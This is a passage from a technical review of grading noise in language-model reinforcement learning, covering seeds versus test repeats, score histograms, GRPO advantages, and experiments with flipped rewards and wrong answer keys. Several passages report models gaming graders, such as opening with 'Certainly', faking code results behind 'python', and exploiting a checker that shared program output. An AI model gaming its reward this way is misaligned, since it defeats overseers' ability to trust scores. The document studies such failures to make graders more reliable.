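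For a claim about training methods in general, they suggest combining the two by adding their variances, which gives about ±4.7 points for a difference between two runs. Their best speed reward scored 14.8 points higher than a correctness reward on the same tests, so the improvement is clear by any of these standards.

Wang advises comparing two models on identical questions, so the bootstrap should also draw the same tasks for both. Wang shows the benefit by comparing two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. There was no meaningful difference when tasks were drawn separately for each run, but with the same tasks for both, the difference was 1.7 times its standard error. Also averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that ratio to 3.5.

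Liu and colleagues resampled the 32 tasks of Accelerate Bench 10,000 times. The leading agent scored 8.0 points above the next, with a bootstrap interval from 0.0 to 17.3. They say these intervals cover only variation between tasks, and they treat noise from re-judging as additional. Under Wang's decomposition, however, a single score per task already includes that task's grading noise, and resampling captures this noise if the errors are independent between tasks. The bootstrap misses any error that all tasks share, such as the effect of an unlucky training seed.

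### More seeds, more tasks or more scorings?

A study that repeats its measurements at several levels can show which kind of repetition is worth adding. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) did this with small agents that search for a red ball on a grid. The agents are not language models and take only minutes to train, which made 60 runs practical. The study trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each, tested them on 64 maps and replayed every test three times.

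With S seeds, N maps and R replays, the variance of an agent's average score is

seed variance / S + seed-by-map variance / (S × N) + replay variance / (S × N × R) + map variance / N

The seed-by-map term covers maps that suit some trained agents better than others. The last term matters only for claims about new maps, because all agents face the same maps when the set is fixed. Replays use the same weights, but the agent chooses its actions again each time, so they measure variation in behaviour rather than grading noise.

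Replay noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for one kind of agent and 37% for the other. The study also judged whether each run's agent had learned the task, which required two consecutive test scores of at least 75%. Replay noise made up 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no verdict, and replaying the same saved agents changed it for 8 of 30 runs, another case of a pass mark enlarging small errors.

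How much extra tests help therefore depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in final success takes 11 seeds with one test each, or 9 with three tests each. For a 10-point difference in the share of yes verdicts, testing each seed three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46.

Neither helps much with claims about new maps. Measuring the difference between the two kinds of agent to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed maps, but 178 seeds if the estimate is meant to apply to maps in general. Adding maps would be more efficient than adding seeds.

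### Too few repeats, and errors that repeat

All these calculations depend on estimated variances, and estimates from only a few repeats are poor. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of training data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

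The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. According to Verma's formula, detecting a 2-point gain would take 21 seeds per method at the lower end of that interval and about 3,000 at the upper end. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and 0.8 to 1.3 times with thirty. Pooling deviations across recipes, as Chambon and colleagues did, gives a steadier estimate if the recipes are about equally variable.

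Estimates of reliability are also imprecise. The five rewrites timed twice gave an estimate of 0.67, but its 95% interval, under the usual assumption of normal errors, runs from 0 to 0.96. With 40 attempts timed twice and the same estimated variances, the interval would still run from about 0.45 to 0.81.

More repeats can fix that problem, but they cannot expose scoring distortion. In the robot study, all five programs for one instruction got the full reward, so the rewards had no variance. Yet the log showed a cube 95 centimetres from its target, and the permitted error was 5 centimetres. The checker ran inside the generated program and shared its output, so text the program printed could affect the verdict.

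Huang and colleagues found at least 19 programs in that training run that were rewarded even though their logs recorded such a failure. They had saved only one program per instruction, so the true number may be higher. They found these errors by comparing the rewards with the distances in the logs. For future tests, they propose using a separate program to measure where the cubes end up.

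## What can the distribution of scores reveal?

Repeating measurements takes extra grading time, but a training run already produces thousands of scores that are easy to plot. Each plot should cover a single task, because if half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, a histogram of all the scores has two peaks even when the scores for each task have only one. A group of eight attempts is too small for a histogram, but several groups of attempts at the same task can be combined if the model has changed little between them.

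### Patterns and their explanations

Each of the patterns below can come from a fault in the scoring or from something harmless, and the histogram alone can't show which.

| Pattern in the scores | Possible fault | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at zero | The floor hides different failures, or the grader rejects good work | The task is too hard for the model | Read the failure logs and score a solution known to be good |
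| Spike at full marks | The grader has a loophole, or the scale can't separate good attempts | The model has mastered the task | Read some attempts and run them on new inputs |
| A few isolated values | Rounding hides real differences | The task has only a few outcomes | Plot the raw measurements beside the scores |
| Two separate humps | The attempts ran on two kinds of machine, or some took a shortcut | There are two ways to solve the task | Label the attempts by machine, date and method |
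| Cluster just beside a threshold | Measurement error decides which attempts pass | Many programs naturally run at that speed | Re-score the attempts near the threshold |
| Long tail of high scores | A ratio enlarges errors in very short times | A few programs are exceptionally fast | Time them again and check their output |

Isolated values are useful when each one corresponds to a known outcome. Rickesh and colleagues add up points for a correct answer, the requested format and an answer that the grader can extract, so only five totals are possible. A correct answer scores 2.75 in the right format and 1.75 in the wrong one, a wrong answer scores −0.25 or −1.25, and a response without an extractable answer scores −2.75.

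Their training log starts at −2.75, so the grader found no answer in any of the attempts in that entry. But when they tested the same model before training, the grader extracted an answer from 99.9% of its responses, and 73.8% of all responses were correct. This suggests that something in the training set-up, such as the prompt or the answer format, caused the low scores. The entry may cover only a few attempts, and reading them would be the quickest way to find the cause.

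Scores can spike near full marks because the scale compresses the differences between programs. Chambon and colleagues' linear run-time reward gives a correct program 1 minus one-tenth of its average duration in seconds. Human solutions averaged 0.088 seconds on the original tests, which would earn 0.991, and a program twice as fast would earn 0.996. A histogram of these rewards would show one spike near 1, but the differences in speed would be visible in a histogram of the durations.

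Scores can also cluster near full marks because the model is exploiting the grader. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and test results diverge, the book advises checking the components of the reward first.

Raw measurements can have artificial spikes too. The run times in Chambon and colleagues' data spike at 10 seconds because their service stops any program still running then, whether it would have finished in 11 seconds or an hour.

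The same kind of plot shows how much the position of a threshold matters. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with short tests, few runs take between 2 and 10 seconds, so tightening the time limit from 10 seconds to 2 lowered one model's score only from 44.2% to 42.0%. When few runs take close to the time limit, timing errors rarely change a verdict, but the limit also does little to reward faster code.

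A long tail is normal when scores are ratios, even without noise. If the baseline takes 100 seconds, run times of 50, 20, 10 and 5 seconds give speedups of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The tail is suspicious when the highest scores change after the programs are timed again. For a program that takes 1 second, a timing error of up to 0.2 seconds can put the measured speedup anywhere from 83 to 125.

Scores can form a narrow hump even when the attempts differ in quality. Chambon and colleagues compared two scores for 127,841 human solutions. One was a solution's average rank across tests, and the other was its place when all solutions to the problem were sorted by that average. The two scores put solutions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97, but differed by 12.7 percentile points on average. When solutions are fast on different tests, averaging pulls their scores towards the middle.

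### Scoring known submissions

Programs of known quality show where zero and full marks lie on a histogram. For the 100-second program, three are especially useful:

- **The unchanged program** shows which score means "no improvement" and how widely timing errors scatter around it.
- **A reference solution**, such as an expert's 25-second rewrite, should score about 0.75. If it scores zero, the grader is broken or requires something that the instructions leave out.
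- **An empty answer** should score zero. If it scores more, the formula gives away points by default.

The unchanged program needs perhaps 20 timings. These need to be recorded before the formula replaces negative values with zero, because that step would hide half of the errors. With a 3% error, about 95% of the readings fall between 94 and 106 seconds, so a single reading that shows a saving of less than 6% could be luck. The reference solution also needs repeated timings, since the error may differ for faster programs.

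A fast program with the wrong output is another good control. Chambon and colleagues say their run-time reward gives speed credit only to correct programs. But under the formula in their appendix, a wrong program that finishes almost instantly and a correct program that averages 10 seconds both score close to 0. Scoring one program of each kind before training would reveal this problem.

They checked the newly generated tests against controls, which were human solutions to each problem already verified as correct or incorrect. In a sample of 257 problems, the new tests reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%, but they also reduced the average share of correct solutions that passed from almost 100% to 90%.

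When a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may have a bug that the old tests missed, or the problem may have several right answers but the grader accepts only one. Chambon and colleagues found examples by reading individual cases. On one problem, the new inputs were so large that most correct solutions timed out, and only 12% passed. On another, the tests caught 26 incorrect solutions and rejected only three supposedly correct ones, all of which had bugs.

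The purpose of a test also affects how to read its failures. The researchers discarded a correctness test if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it. For speed tests they allowed up to 90%, because those tests are meant to separate slow solutions from fast ones.

### Forty attempts at one program

Suppose a model makes 40 attempts, in five groups of eight, to speed up the 100-second program. The reward is the fraction of time saved if the program passes every test. Wrong programs and programs that save no time get zero. The grader's records show:

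- seven programs with wrong output
- two programs that did not compile
- one attempt on which the timing machine crashed
- 22 correct programs that took 94, 95, 96, 96, 97, 97, 98, 98, 99, 99, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 103, 104, 105 and 106 seconds
- eight correct programs that took 28, 29, 30, 30, 31, 31, 32 and 33 seconds

| Reward | Attempts | Histogram | Raw records |
|---|---|---|---|
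| 0 | 21 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | 7 wrong outputs, 2 compile errors, 1 crash, 11 correct programs at 100–106 s |
| 0.01–0.06 | 11 | ■■■■■■■■■■■ | Correct programs at 94–99 s |
| 0.07–0.66 | 0 | | |
| 0.67–0.72 | 8 | ■■■■■■■■ | Correct programs at 28–33 s |

According to the raw records, just over half of the zero rewards belong to correct programs, and one belongs to an attempt that the grader never timed. From the rewards alone, the model would seem to fail in about half of its attempts, make a small improvement in 11 and make a large improvement in eight.

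The 11 small improvements also look doubtful when compared with the 11 correct programs that scored zero. The times of all 22 programs form a single hump with an average of 99.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.3 seconds. Timing the unchanged program 22 times with an error of 3 seconds would give a standard deviation between 2.1 and 3.9 seconds in 95% of cases. So there is no evidence that any of the 22 rewrites changed the speed. Because scores can't go below zero, timing noise that made a program look slower gave a score of zero, while noise that made it look faster gave a small improvement.

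The eight fast programs are far outside the noise band, but they could have stored the answer to a known test input. To rule that out, someone has to read them and run them on new inputs. If all eight use a better algorithm and still give correct output, the 40 attempts consist of eight real improvements, 22 correct programs with no measurable gain, nine failures and one missing measurement.

The noise still affects training. Suppose one of the five groups contains no fast program, and its rewards are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and five zeros. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.019, so the attempt with the luckiest timing gets an advantage of +2.06.

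### Summary numbers

Nobody can inspect a histogram for every task at every step, so training logs should include summary statistics. The table gives four for the 40 attempts.

| Number | Value for the 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| Share of tied groups | 0% |
| Standard deviation within a group | 0.019 in the group without a fast program, 0.25 in a group with rewards of 0.70, 0.02 and six zeros |
| Number of distinct rewards | 13 |
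| Spread between attempts / spread between re-scorings | About 12 for all correct programs, 1.1 for the 22 slow ones |

**The share of tied groups** shows how often a comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) reports the reverse, the share of tasks whose rewards have nonzero variance. Groups where every attempt failed suggest that the tasks are too hard, and groups where every attempt passed suggest that they are too easy, so it helps to count the two separately. When Chambon and colleagues began one training run with pass-or-fail speed rewards, about 40% to 50% of groups tied, mostly because every attempt failed.

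**The standard deviation within a group** also catches groups that are close to tied. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains a model together with the criteria for scoring it, argues that the warning sign is a loss of spread within groups rather than a low average reward. Although 12.19% of its basic rewards were at the limit where the formula clips them, only 4.56% of its groups of candidate criteria tied, so a visible spike at a limit doesn't have to produce many ties.

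For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that this standard deviation directly sets the strength of the GRPO update:

update = √(k(G − k)) / G × (average s of the passes − average s of the fails)

Here k of the G attempts pass, s is ∇ log p(attempt), and the first factor is the group's standard deviation, which is 0.50 when four of eight attempts pass and 0.33 when one does. The identity doesn't extend to continuous scores, because with those scores the division makes small and large differences count equally.

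Plotting each group's standard deviation against its average reward shows why the spread is small. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) plotted this for a model that operates phone apps. The groups were widely scattered before training. Afterwards, many had almost no spread, especially those with an average reward near 1, so a common cause was that every attempt succeeded.

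The same paper tracks the share of advantages smaller than 0.1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this share can be low even when noise produced the advantages. In the earlier example of eight equally good programs, timing error produced all the advantages, but only one was below 0.1 after the division.

**The number of distinct rewards** reveals rounding. Chambon and colleagues' leaderboard score typically ranks a program among about 66 solutions, so it changes in steps of about 1.5 percentile points. Repeated timing changes the closely related average rank by about 3 points, so the rounding loses little that the timer could have measured. But many distinct rewards don't prove that a score is informative, since noise also creates new values.

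**The ratio of spreads** is the only one of the four that accounts for grading noise. It divides the standard deviation of single scores from different attempts by the standard deviation of repeated scores of one attempt. The reliability from the previous section follows directly:

reliability of one score = 1 − 1 / ratio²

A ratio of 1 means the differences are all noise, and a ratio of 2 gives a reliability of 0.75. The high ratio of 12 for all 30 correct programs comes almost entirely from the gap between the fast and slow programs. For the 22 slow programs, the ratio is 1.1, which is consistent with pure noise.

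The spread of scores alone is therefore an imperfect measure of a task's usefulness. Wang and colleagues rank tasks by reward variance because it is an easily computed substitute for the signal-to-noise ratio. This works if the grader is about equally noisy on every task. Otherwise, a task with an erratic timer can outrank one with small but real differences. *Expand and Prune* (2025) found that a large share of the rewards in groups sampled from generative models lay close to the group's average, so even a little noise can hide the differences between them.

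### Screening tasks by their run times

Some tasks give a timer so little to measure that it makes sense to drop them before training. Chambon and colleagues average the run times of the correct human solutions on each test, and then calculate how much these averages vary from test to test:

spread = interquartile range of the averages / median of the averages

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, so one very slow test can't inflate the result. A problem qualifies if its spread is at least 0.3. The table shows the share of 2,423 problems that qualified with each kind of test.

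| Tests | Problems that qualify |
|---|---|
| Original, public | 1.0% |
| Original, private | 3.8% |
| Original, generated | 3.6% |
| Added for correctness | 15.2% |
| Added with large inputs | 48.2% |

In one rejected problem, nearly all tests took about 0.065 seconds, and the spread was 0.01. In a problem that qualified, the spread was 0.74, and the slowest 30% of the tests took 44% of the total time.

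The filter compares tests with one another. The researchers decided against comparing human solutions because the spread between them depends on which ones people happened to submit. A few very inefficient solutions could make a problem look informative even if all its tests were too short to time reliably. The drawback of comparing tests is that a problem can qualify because its inputs vary in size, even if every solution uses the same algorithm.

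To test the filter, they trained a model on problems it had rejected, rewarding programs in the fastest 30%. After 5,000 steps, the share of the model's programs that were both correct and that fast was 43.5% lower than after training on problems that passed the filter. This supports the filter but probably overstates its benefit, because the test problems had all passed it too and so resembled the accepted training problems more than the rejected ones.

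### Replaying human solutions through a reward

A second screening method tests the scoring formula itself. A training run with the 7-billion-parameter model took about a day on eight machines with eight processors each, so Chambon and colleagues could not test every formula by training a model with it. They instead built an offline simulator that keeps the scoring code but replaces the model's attempts with human solutions and the live timer with stored run times.

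The simulator starts with weak human solutions and moves gradually to strong ones, recording what share pass. Plotting the pass rate against quality, both from 0 to 1, gives a curve for each formula. The curve is a flat line at the top if the formula passes everything, or at the bottom if it passes nothing. The researchers hoped for a curve close to the diagonal, where the pass rate rises steadily with quality.

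They then compared the curves with the results of 20 training set-ups for the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives rank correlations between features of the curve and the trained model's scores. p₁₀₀ measures correctness alone, while p₅₀ and p₃₀ also require speed.

| Feature of the curve | p₁₀₀ | p₅₀ | p₃₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the diagonal | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| How consistently the pass rate rises with quality | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
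| Steepness | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average pass rate | 0.19 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| Noisiness around the smoothed curve | −0.34 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Formulas that ranked human solutions correctly tended to produce models that wrote faster code. No feature reliably predicted correctness. The noisiness of the curve had almost no correlation with p₃₀ (−0.002).

This result does not show that timing noise is harmless. The simulator uses stored run times, so a solution has the same run time whenever the simulator draws it. The curve wobbles because each step draws different solutions, not because of grading noise. Also, with only 20 set-ups, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.44.

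The simulator also covers a much wider range of quality than a single group does. A formula can rank human solutions well from slowest to fastest and still give the same reward to eight similar attempts by one model. Chambon and colleagues use the simulator mainly to discard formulas that are clearly too strict, too lenient or too flat. They say it is still unclear whether the simulator can rank the remaining formulas.

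## How much reward noise can training absorb?

Re-scoring and histograms show how noisy a grader is. To test whether a model can still learn despite the noise, researchers take a reliable grader, deliberately reverse some of its verdicts and train a model on the result. In some experiments, models learned almost as well with 20% to 40% of the verdicts reversed, while in others, reversing 10% did visible harm. The outcome depends on which verdicts the researchers reversed, the training algorithm and what the model already knew.

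### The direction of learning

A pass-or-fail grader can pass wrong attempts or fail right ones. The quantity J, which statisticians call Youden's index, combines the two error rates:

J = probability that a right attempt passes − probability that a wrong attempt passes
= 1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and −1 for one that gets every verdict wrong.

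Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of J decides whether training makes right attempts more common or less. They assume random errors, so every right attempt has the same chance of a false fail and every wrong attempt the same chance of a false pass. Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p, and the false-pass rate is f. Wrong attempts then earn f on average, right attempts earn f + J, and all attempts together earn f + Jp. Subtracting that average gives

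expected advantage of a right attempt = J × (1 − p)

expected advantage of a wrong attempt = −J × p

If J is positive, right attempts get positive advantages on average and wrong ones get negative advantages. If J is negative, the signs reverse, and the model learns to avoid right answers.

Suppose the grader randomly reverses 30% of its verdicts on right attempts and 30% on wrong ones. J is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If half of the attempts are right, the expected advantage is +0.2 for a right attempt and −0.2 for a wrong one, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 with a perfect grader. The expected update still favours right answers, but it is only 40% as strong.

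To calculate the speed of learning, Rad and colleagues give the model a single adjustable number, the log-odds of a right attempt. With GRPO, the expected update to that number is proportional to J × p(1−p) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Converting log-odds back into a probability multiplies this by p(1−p) again:

change in p per step = step size × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

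At p = 0.5, σ is 0.5 with or without the 30% flips, so learning runs at 40% of its normal speed. At p = 0.1, the flips raise σ from 0.30 to 0.47, and the speed falls to about 25%.

According to this model, as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast training reaches right answers but not whether it does. This assumes large groups, small steps, unlimited training, at least an occasional right attempt, and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the pull back towards the starting model grows as the model moves away, until it balances the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens that push, so training settles closer to the starting model, however long it runs.

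### Reversing single verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight attempts and no drift penalty, and they decided independently for each attempt whether to reverse its verdict. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first try.

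| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was just below zero. Part of that collapse may be due to answer length. Rad and colleagues point out that a worsening model can write answers too long to finish, which their software scores as zero even when the grader would have passed them. The runs ended while the models trained with noisier rewards were still behind, so it's unclear from these runs whether those models would eventually have caught up.

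The two settings with J = 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, and the false passes did more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their results on the last stage of training, but those results predict the opposite, that accuracy approaches 100% faster when there are no false fails. The early stage of training explains the difference better. At a success rate of 12.8%, a grader with 70% false fails passes about 4% of attempts, which gives a σ of 0.19. With 70% false passes, the grader passes about 74% of attempts, and σ is 0.44. Dividing by σ makes learning start 2.3 times as fast with the false fails, although J is the same.

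### Reversing whole groups

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every right attempt at those questions scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. With 40% of questions flipped, which makes J 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped, which makes J zero.

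The noisy run lost little accuracy and learned faster than expected. With undivided advantages, J = 0.2 should make learning five times slower, yet scores had levelled off within 150 steps. Optimisers such as Adam may partly explain this, because they rescale the gradient, so weakening it doesn't shrink the steps proportionally. Another likely reason is that most of the improvement needed little information about which answers were right. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using up to 40 phrases such as "we know that", while penalising repetition. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then declined because the model kept re-examining its solutions until it ran out of space for an answer.

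A programming study has more repeated runs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, using groups of 16 attempts at the same problem. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. To add noise, they reversed every test result for every attempt in a randomly chosen share of groups, and they made a new random choice each time a problem came up. The table gives the average score on 90 validation problems at two fixed points late in training. The model scored 48.7% before training.

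| Groups reversed | J | Seeds | Score | Difference from clean, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 89.0% | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 35.5% | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss is small up to 30% noise, but the intervals include losses of three or four points and reflect only variation between seeds. Gupta and Joshi describe the study as showing tolerance up to 15%, but Plesner and colleagues name no general limit in the current version, which includes additional runs. The noise did not affect the 0.25 penalty for answers without a code block, so even the runs at 50% noise still had one reliable signal to learn from.

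### One attempt or the whole group

At the same error rate, Plesner and colleagues found that independent errors did more harm than shared ones. They reversed 10% of results in four ways and compared final scores for Qwen3 8B:

| What they reversed together | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 88.4% |
| All results for a group | 88.3% |
| One test, for all attempts in a group | 88.1% |
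| All tests for one attempt | 86.3% |
| Each single test result | 85.2% |

The last two rows rest on two seeds each, but single runs with another model, GLM4 9B, also favoured shared errors.

Reversing every reward in a group multiplies each advantage by −1, so the group's update has its usual size but the wrong direction. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Groups with tied rewards stay tied, so their advantages remain zero. But independent errors, such as those from flaky tests, break ties, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarges the errors. This happens more often as the model improves, because more groups consist entirely of correct attempts.

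Lv and colleagues expected the reverse and flipped whole questions because they thought that flipping single attempts would only slow training. Both views may be right because the algorithms differ. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, whereas GRPO compares it with the group average. If a question has four right attempts and all their rewards are flipped, PPO lowers the probability of all four, but under GRPO each reward equals the group average, so the question has no effect.

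### Model families and training settings

Models differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters also tolerated having 40% of rewards flipped, though it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to zero accuracy on MATH-500 with 30% flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. With clean rewards, it had also done much worse than the Qwen models.

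The same Llama model did not prove fragile when Plesner and colleagues trained it on code. Its best score was 65.8% with clean rewards and between 64.3% and 67.8% with various amounts of whole-group noise. Each noisy setting had only one run. Even the clean runs later fell to about 50%, so noise was not this model's main problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split between models when answer keys were wrong. For each selected question, it sampled 96 answers from the model and replaced the correct key with the most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all of the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

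The effect of noise also depends on training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that independent reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a drift penalty, and either can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also lacked clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

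### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

Clipping is one reason random rewards can strengthen habits that a model already has, such as Qwen2.5-Math's useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Training often uses one batch for several updates, and clipping compares a token's new probability with its old one. In the set-up of Plesner and colleagues, the permitted ratio runs from 0.8 to 1.28. Above that range, only negative advantages still have an effect, and they lower the token's probability. Below it, only positive advantages have an effect, and they raise it. Random rewards cancel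 out inside the range, but outside it they pull the ratio back. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. It can fall below the lower limit, so clipping can only pull up the probability of a token that the model already strongly favours.

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem from MATH-500, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On newly written problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also notes that methods based on noisy or random rewards do not carry over from Qwen2.5 to Llama or OLMo.

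A third explanation is that random rewards help whenever the model is already good at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of logic task that suited the models. The rewards did not help Llama in mathematics, or either model on harder logic problems. Memorised test questions alone would not produce that pattern. Supporters of this explanation also calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open.

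Whichever explanation is right, a high score after noisy training doesn't prove that the model learned from the remaining signal. This doubt applies to Lv and colleagues' result because it comes from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500. Random verdicts did not help in their 50% setting, which offers some reassurance. Rad and colleagues' code experiments are more convincing because accuracy fell steadily as J fell.

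### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key stays wrong every time the question comes up, so it is scoring distortion, and it passes only one particular wrong answer. If no attempt gives that answer, all attempts fail, the group ties and the question produces no update. If some attempts give it, J for that question is negative. Keys taken from a model's own mistakes are therefore especially harmful, because the model is likely to repeat those mistakes.

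Bridgewater, an investment firm with an AI research lab, rechecked a set of supposedly incorrect answer keys used for such experiments and found that 16% were correct. After removing those, it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers only. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 9% lower than after clean training, and also lower than after rewarding only the answer's format. Beating the format reward is a stricter test than beating the untrained model, because it shows whether the model learned anything from the answer keys beyond presentation.

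### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can't learn to exploit random scoring errors. If a wrong answer passes because of something the model can write, training can make that feature more common, which raises the error rate during the run. Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3. Both models started at about 20% accuracy.

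Random grading errors mostly slowed learning. Consistently marking certain correct answers wrong had the same effect when the model could avoid giving those kinds of answers. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Both models improved at arithmetic after finding a way around this: Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

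False passes had worse effects. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

J alone would not have predicted this collapse. The grader still passed every right answer, so J was 1 minus the false-pass rate and could not be negative. The sign rule fails here because it assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass. An invented result beside the word "python" always passed, while an honest calculation passed only if it was right. At first, honest calculations were right about a fifth of the time, so pretending to run code earned more reward on average.

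Egashira and colleagues trained models on many three-word triggers to see which were harmful. Common phrases that usually accompany wrong answers led to collapse, while those that accompany right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that accompany wrong answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to exploitable errors.

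Graders in ordinary use also have such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that approved typical opening phrases. After training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". But some false passes are harmless. In another study they cover, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on complete tests by only 0.2, and the model did not learn to produce more false passes over 800 steps.

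Learned graders can mix both kinds of error. Lv and colleagues trained reward models that judged 85%, 75% and 65% of answers correctly. If good and bad answers were equally common and had equal error rates, J would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In direct comparisons of answers, training with the best reward model gave a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the second, but 25 points over the third. Random flips had done little harm in mathematics even at J = 0.2. The weakest reward model's scores were also closer together, so its error rate may not explain the whole loss.

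### From flipped verdicts to timers

The effect of timing error, unlike that of a flip, depends on how far apart two programs' running times are. With a 3% error, single timings put programs that take 92 and 90 seconds in the wrong order about 30% of the time. For that pair, the timer is as unreliable as a grader with 30% flips, which has J = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. Programs that take 90 and 70 seconds are practically never put in the wrong order, while the order of two equally fast programs is random. No single flip rate therefore describes the timer, and it becomes less reliable at ordering the model's attempts if their running times become more alike during training.

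Random flips also shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong attempts, to 40% of its true size when J is 0.4. Timing noise doesn't shrink average reward differences if the timer is right on average and rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, so a noisy timer can do less harm than flips that put attempts in the wrong order equally often.

J can be calculated for the timer once there is a pass mark. If a saving of at least 10% counts as right, three of the eight programs from the first section are right and five are wrong. The right ones pass 82% of the time on average and the wrong ones 7%, so J is about 0.75. But the errors are concentrated near the mark. The 90-second program should pass and the 92-second program should fail, yet their pass rates differ by only 0.27. With the mark at 20%, J for all eight programs is almost 1.

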